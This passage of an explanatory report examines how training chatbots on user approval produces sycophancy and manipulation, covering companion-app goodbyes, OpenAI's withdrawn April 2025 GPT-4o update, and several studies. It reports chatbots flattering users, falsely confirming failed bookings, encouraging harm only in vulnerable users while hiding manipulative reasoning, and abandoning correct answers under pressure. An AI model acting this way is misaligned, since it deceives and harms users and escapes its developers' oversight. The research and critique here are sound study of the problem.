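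Nobody has shown that training for engagement caused these replies. Chai had published a method for rewarding continued conversation, but it had the lowest rate of the five. Its system may have changed since 2023, however. Some replies, such as one in which the character grabs the user's arm, look like ordinary romantic fiction, which a language model can imitate without engagement training. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from training, developers' instructions or something else. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave.

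To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

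| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed, in seconds | Messages sent | Intent to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered her | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
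| Says she needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages, and amounts to about three extra ones. An extra 80 seconds is at most a small harm, and many people would ask a friend what the "one more thing" was. But enjoyment wasn't what kept participants there. The hint worked by making them curious, and all five replies made some people angry enough to write back. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave.

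In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Real companions may have more influence than Jessie had, particularly with the other appeals. De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to the Harvard Gazette article *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). These users may find it much harder to ignore a plea not to leave.

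The last column of the table is relevant to the argument that customers will punish bad behavior. People who read the clingy or coercive replies were much more likely to say they would abandon the app, and more likely to say they would warn others about it. Some participants in the Jessie experiment complained about the chatbot on Reddit, where one compared it to an abusive former partner. But the hint, which kept people longest, caused no detectable increase in either intention. A company that tested all five replies would have a commercial reason to drop the clingy and coercive ones and keep the hint.

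These were intentions about an imaginary app, and real users might tire of a companion that keeps prolonging conversations. Noticing the tactic also gives people some protection. A 2026 research summary by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School reports that curiosity was less effective at keeping people in the conversation when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. But people can easily miss subtle tactics. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral replies side by side. Participants readily objected to blatant tactics such as false claims of authority, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behavior. A few recognized the manipulation but still preferred those replies because they found them comforting or entertaining.

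## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Chai and Meta set out to make their chatbots engaging. OpenAI had broader aims for ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, but it also trained ChatGPT partly on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests sycophancy.

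OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), explained the training and testing.

### What changed in training

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, as Meta did with its assistant. OpenAI scores each response with a weighted mix of several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

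The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may give a thumbs-up only because they enjoyed a compliment.

After the update, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." The example comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Suppose the model could have given either of two replies, with these invented scores:

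| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Few people would pay for this" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| "This has potential" | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The candid reply scores higher overall until the thumbs signal makes up about 43 percent of the total. Above that, training favors flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the candid reply.

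The update also included changes to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to the freshness of its data. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example, the candid reply starts 0.23 ahead. If three changes each cut that lead by 0.1, any two would leave it narrowly ahead, but all three would put the flattering reply first, so testing the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

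OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual reward weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so they can't show how much of the flattery that signal caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Meta's experiments with heart emojis make that explanation more plausible, because its assistant also became more effusive as the weight on users' approval rose.

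### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI ran new versions on sets of test questions, had experienced staff chat with them, tested them for safety, and ran A/B tests with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, which doesn't include complimenting a user's bad business plan. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

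According to four employees who spoke to the Times, OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidates for the update, and users preferred the responses of one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI confirms that people in the A/B tests seemed to like the update, and that these tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

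The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. Meta discovered that its version 12 had gone wrong when it saw the reward model's scores rise while use fell. OpenAI saw no such conflict with HH, because ratings and use both rose.

OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off" and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees gave the Times a different account. They said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If they are right, OpenAI released the update despite a specific warning, which is a worse mistake than overlooking a vague sense of unease.

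Either way, OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than its testers' impressions. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, offers a sympathetic explanation. Odd models are common during development, their faults are hard to pinpoint, and a company with perhaps hundreds of favorable signals will find it risky to rely on a few people's judgment.

### Withdrawn within days

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly began posting examples of absurd praise. One asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT told him he might be closer to that than he realized. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which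 took about 24 hours.

Facebook took more than a year to act on a proposal to stop rewarding angry reactions. OpenAI acted in three days, partly because the fault was easy to demonstrate. Anyone could ask ChatGPT a silly question and post the answer, whereas Facebook users who see an angry post can't see the ranking weight that put it in their feed.

Public ridicule clearly put pressure on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that customers left. OpenAI says it monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, but doesn't say that usage fell. The people mocking ChatGPT on social media may not have been typical users, since the random sample in the A/B test had liked the update. If most users still liked it, OpenAI withdrew a version that was doing well on the company's own metrics. That would be to its credit, but it would also mean that relying on those metrics would not have corrected the problem.

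Users' opinions of an assistant can also change with experience. A journalist covering the episode for Fortune (2025) admitted that the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. A user might give a thumbs-up on the first day and stop trusting the assistant a month later, much as Google's users learned to ignore bad ads.

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

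- It would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It might let volunteers try some versions first.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first change most directly addresses the mistake OpenAI made in April. It depends on managers being willing to reject a version that users like, and no test can guarantee that they will.

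### The milder version that stayed

OpenAI said the version it restored had "more balanced behavior." That version, known internally as GG, dated only from late March. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. It remained the default for more than three months after the rollback.

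GPT-4o's tendency to please probably came from more than one bad update. According to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization," and some warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

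Early versions that OpenAI had trained heavily this way did little better on its internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. OpenAI also saw a large rise in daily users, which a person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump." Users may have had good reasons to prefer these versions, such as clearer writing or a friendlier tone, but the same preferences could also reward flattery.

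The harm from this milder version is harder to establish than its popularity. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, said most of its 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of by far the most popular chatbot, so it would feature in most such cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Some families are suing OpenAI over these harms.

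OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any population as large as ChatGPT's user base will have such symptoms, so the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill. But a model that agrees with a delusion could make it worse.

### The demand for GPT-4o's return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable," and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Many users were furious. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human."

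Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for customers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. He conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of the model's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. By August 12, GPT-4o was available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

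These customers may have wanted GPT-4o back for reasons other than flattery. Some had built their work around it, and OpenAI (2026) says they wanted more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to another model. Others missed its warmth, and a model can be warm without praising bad ideas. But warmth and flattery are hard to separate in practice. To Vima, which carries Wall Street Journal articles, reported in February 2026 that GPT-4o's popularity and its potential for harm seemed to come from the same habit of mirroring and encouraging people. The article also quotes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide, so the people who wanted it back may have been right that it helped them.

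The episode also weakens the idea that subscriptions give a company better incentives than advertising does. Market pressure had helped remove the most extreme flattery in April. But *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August. Paying customers pushed the company to restore the model, which was more sycophantic than its replacement.

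OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts on February 13, 2026, 15 days after announcing the date. Business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until April 3. OpenAI said it removed the model because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and newer models now offered similar warmth. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm.

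The 0.1 percent figure probably understates demand for GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose it, and paying users had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1 percent could be hundreds of thousands of users. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some objected to the newer model's colder personality.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

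Three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the April update, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

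This is a better goal than the watch time YouTube pursued, because someone who gets a correct answer in one minute counts as a success. But OpenAI also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to useful things. People may also return every day to a chatbot that flatters them, and HH had done well on this measure.

Competition soon made return rates more important. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

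At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red." Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed that he had sent a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman asked in the memo for "better use of user signals" and cited topping LM Arena as an example of what he was aiming for. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that it can make ChatGPT warmer but not too agreeable.

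OpenAI was asking for more use of the kind of data that had contributed to the flattery, while it was worried about losing users. This doesn't mean that it went back to its April methods. User signals can also reveal wrong answers and needless refusals, and the company says it has limited their influence. In 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Users can now also set ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, which reduces the need for one default personality to please everyone but lets people choose a chatbot that praises them.

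### Sycophancy in newer models

GPT-5 seems to have been less sycophantic than GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on Wizwand, a site that compiles test results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5. That would be a fall of nearly two-thirds, though the figures are secondhand. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but failed to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

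*SPINE*, a benchmark by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), suggests that long conversations are still a weakness for chatbots. A language model played a stubborn user who was wrong about something and argued for up to 25 turns, responding to whatever the chatbot said. In one run, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in on turn 12, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

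The researchers tested four commercial models on 100 questions that contained a false claim and 100 that rested on a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model had endorsed the false claim or stereotype by a given turn. The figures for false claims include the 2 to 8 percent of questions that the model got wrong at the start.

| Model | False claim, 5 turns | False claim, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
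|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

OpenAI's model was the most resistant to pressure, but it still stopped giving the correct answer in most of the long arguments about facts. With only 100 questions, its small lead over Claude after 25 turns could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, although a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

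Few users argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT misleads people in ordinary use. They also measure how often it gives in under pressure, whereas after the April update ChatGPT praised people who hadn't argued at all. Anthropic's audits are more relevant to that problem because they count unprompted praise. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports average scores of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for its predecessor, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Anthropic sells the models it scored, and its scores can't be compared with the SPINE results.

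OpenAI has also set rules about emotional dependence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's newest flagship model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It also reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of emotional reliance among users under 18.

Of the tactics that simulated users tried in SPINE, emotional appeals were the most closely associated with the models giving in. The models weakened their position in 44 percent of the turns with such an appeal. This is a particular concern for ChatGPT because OpenAI acknowledged after the April update that people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice. Someone upset about a breakup or a failing business is likely to make emotional appeals without meaning to manipulate, and may badly need to hear that they are wrong.

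## Experiments on training chatbots with user approval

OpenAI's accounts of its April 2025 update can't show how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up ratings, but experiments can isolate the effect of that training. They can also test separately whether training a chatbot on people's approval makes it behave badly and whether people approve of the bad behavior when they encounter it. The comparison with social media depends on both being true, because if users disliked flattery, training on their ratings would remove it.

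In 2023, well before that update, a team led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic reported that chatbots tended to confirm users' beliefs, and found some evidence that training on human feedback contributed. It remained unclear how much of the tendency came from this training and how much from the human writing that models learn from first.

### Training on thumbs from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to maximize users' approval. Experimenting on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical, so the team used other language models to simulate the users.

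They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks with a large number of simulated users.
2. The model playing each user rates the chatbot's replies.
3. The researchers train the chatbot to write more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.
4. The updated chatbot starts new conversations, and the cycle continues until ratings stop rising.

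The third step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label on each reply. Companies get these labels from their users for free, whereas most training on human feedback requires someone to compare two replies to the same message.

The simulated users brought four kinds of problem:

- Some wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
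- Some asked for a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.
- Some were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- Some asked political questions that revealed their own views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

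This behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma 2 models also became much worse, including one that was more than three times as large.

The experiment shows that earlier safety training gave little protection once users rewarded such replies. It doesn't show that real people would reward them, because the researchers built the users' poor judgment into the simulation. The booking case is the most realistic because it doesn't require a gullible user. Almost anyone would give a thumbs-up to a reply saying their flight was confirmed if they couldn't see the error message.

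### When only 2 percent of users reward bad behavior

Most people who talk to a chatbot about a drug habit probably don't want to be encouraged to continue it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users. Ordinary users gave good ratings to sound advice, while a vulnerable minority, as few as 2 percent of users, gave them to encouragement. The chatbot also saw background on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on it.

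The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent of users who were vulnerable, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even in a version of the experiment that didn't label the vulnerable users as gullible.

An example with invented numbers shows why training leads to this strategy. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users and 30 percent of vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to sound advice, while 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of vulnerable users give one to encouragement. The chatbot then gets the most approval by giving sound advice to ordinary users and encouragement to vulnerable ones.

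| What the chatbot does | Share of users who give a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.790 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.802 |

The chatbot earns the most approval by encouraging only the vulnerable users. In an A/B test, the company would see approval rise by 1.2 points and have no reason to investigate further.

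Standard safety tests might not help either. The researchers gave their chatbots public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behavior. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those from before training. After its April update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, but a test that doesn't imitate vulnerable users could miss behavior aimed only at them.

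The researchers also had one chatbot write out its reasoning before each reply. In that reasoning, the chatbot often described manipulating or deceiving the user, nearly always supposedly for the user's own good, but it didn't mention this in its replies. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot was following a strategy. But a company that read the reasoning would have found warnings that weren't in the ratings.

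### Why filters and safety data helped only in part

To keep the benefits of user ratings while blocking the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy conversations, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

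The researchers then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard the harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that followed a written list of principles and one that rated harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often reduced the harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking conversations, the filter caught the false confirmations. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter usually didn't flag.

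The filter failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. It removed the worst replies but let borderline ones through. Among those, the more encouraging replies got the best ratings, so each round of training made the chatbot more encouraging. Eventually, it produced many replies that the filter would have rejected.

In both cases, users' approval still determined which of the remaining replies the training favored. The filters might have worked better with a more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, which was small even for 2024. But a better filter would also have to recognize subtler manipulation, and the booking case suggests that training will steer the chatbot toward whatever the filter misses.

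### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to like bad behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience could make a model less honest without that preference built in. They trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

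El and Zou had a model write two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the version most of them chose. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout.

The researchers measured success by each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, so 50 percent would mean that training made no difference. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o check 1,024 messages from each model. The table gives the results for the second training method, whose models usually won more often.

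| Task and type of falsehood | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with falsehoods before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
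| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model won more often and wrote more falsehoods. Both models also used more populist language in their campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more in their social media posts.

The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look more precise than it is. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. Deception rose by 5.7 percent with the method that produced the sales gain. The abstract's election figures come from two models.

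Its most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, comes from a single model and method. Qwen wrote about 49 posts with falsehoods instead of 17. That increase is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches, from about 9 to 13, could easily be due to chance. The falsehoods also vary in seriousness. In one example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

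Competing for approval can clearly make a model less honest, but it doesn't always do so, and how often it does depends on the audience. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, by 18 and 19 percent on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

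El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In 925 comparisons, participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time when asked which would make them more likely to buy the product, close to its win rate with the simulated customers. But the participants didn't actually buy anything. One pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't say. A real buyer would notice if the case wasn't silicone and might leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish false claims, which could reduce the effect.

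### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Whether a company should worry about these results depends on how real people respond. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people asking for advice about a conflict with someone else.

The researchers first tested 11 chatbots, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. For one test, they selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

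They then ran three experiments with American participants. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the third, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. In each experiment, some people got a flattering reply or chatbot and others got a more critical one. The table shows the effect of flattery on two answers, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

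| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether it seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made much difference. This suggests that labeling a reply as AI-written would not protect people from flattery.

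Participants who were flattered also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers two of the three experiments, they rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). A company training on these ratings would therefore have reinforced the advice that made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize. In the live conversations, the researchers asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The experiments also measured intentions right after one conversation, and people who felt justified then might still have apologized later.

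### How Claude users rated risky conversations

The best evidence on ratings that people gave in ordinary use comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. For example, some users asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic partner, and others asked it to confirm that someone was persecuting them.

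Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But a service with 100 million daily conversations could still have tens of thousands of such cases a day.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This is what we would expect from Cheng's experiments, but these were real users with their own problems.

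The pattern changed when users described what had happened afterwards. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me." Conversations where users seemed to have acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But conversations where users had clearly adopted false beliefs still got more than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still believed what Claude had confirmed.

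People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those in distress may be unusually grateful for any reply. The same pattern appeared across topics, so the topic is less likely to explain it. But there are no ratings of a more careful answer from the same users, so the data don't show that users preferred the risky one.

They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model favored replies that took over, choosing from more replies would have made them more common, but their rate barely changed in either direction.

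This result is moderately reassuring because it suggests that a carefully trained reward model doesn't share the bias in raw thumbs-up ratings. Meta similarly kept user signals out of the last stage of training its characters. But the reward model didn't discourage the behavior either, so a company that wants less of it will need to target it directly.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

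Researchers need more than one conversation to tell whether people tire of a flattering or affectionate chatbot. In the main experiment of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers used a steering vector to control how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that they multiply by a chosen strength and add to a model's internal activity as it writes. At +1, the chatbot was warm and talked about its supposed feelings. At 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Users find it harder to override a steering vector than a written instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently, so the strength each person experienced stayed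 fairly constant.

Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the 20th session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and got used to the colder ones. They rated both kinds about equally helpful throughout.

Signs of attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and those with relationship-seeking chatbots gave ratings about 6 points higher. Sadness increased over the month in every group, and faster with the warmer chatbots. These chatbots also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in the future. Participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and four weeks of conversations produced no detectable benefit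 to their mental or social health.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting an experience more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. The evidence doesn't fully support the comparison with addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can feel sad about losing something that was good for them. Participants had also agreed to talk every weekday, so the study can't show whether the warm chatbots would have kept people coming back.

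The results suggest that users' preferences limit how warm a company can make its chatbot, since people liked moderately warm chatbots best. But moderate warmth also produced the most attachment, so a company that tuned its chatbot for appeal would come close to maximizing attachment too. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about a quarter of the way from normal to the warmest setting.

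### From ratings to purchases

None of these experiments tracked whether people paid for a chatbot or canceled a subscription, so ratings taken right after a conversation are an uncertain guide to what a company would earn. People who rate a chatbot highly might not buy it, and people who say they would return might not. In Chai's tests with real customers, the chatbot that prolonged conversations most did the least for retention, but some customers canceled their subscriptions when OpenAI took away GPT-4o.

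People can also reject manipulation if they recognize it. Most participants in the small study by Shi and colleagues resisted replies they saw as deceptive. But they could compare each one with a neutral reply, which ordinary users can't do. They were also more likely to miss subtle tactics when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment.

Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on website design that comes closer to measuring purchases. Subtle tricks more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones caused a backlash. Similarly, people in De Freitas's study of companion apps resented clingy replies to a goodbye but not the hint that kept them chatting longest. Market pressure seems likely to remove the most obvious manipulation first and leave the rest.

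### Asking users again later

If people approve of bad advice only at first, a company could train on their opinions after they've had time to reconsider. Suppose a user is angry with her sister, and a chatbot could either write a harsh message for her to send or ask what she wants to happen next. In this invented example, 80 percent of users like the harsh message at first and 60 percent like the question. A week later, after the sister has answered, 45 percent like the message and 65 percent like the question. Training on the later ratings would therefore favor asking the question instead of writing the message.

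The Claude data support this idea for messages that users came to regret. Kirk and colleagues also found that early ratings exaggerate by a factor of more than two how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. But the warm chatbot was still ahead after 20 sessions, so waiting that long would have weakened the incentive without reversing it.

Delaying ratings helps less when users never discover the mistake. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and they might give an even higher rating a month later. A delay can also be too short. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who took harmful advice, such as to start smoking, enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot highly. A rating given a week later would still reward that advice, and waiting ten years for a rating would take too long to help.

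Training on later ratings could create a new problem, because it rewards a chatbot for influencing how people feel before they give the rating. This is close to Russell's worry about recommender systems. Williams and colleagues expect that better methods for training over long periods would make manipulation more effective. When they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, harmful behavior didn't increase much compared with one or two turns. But the training was unstable, so the result is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

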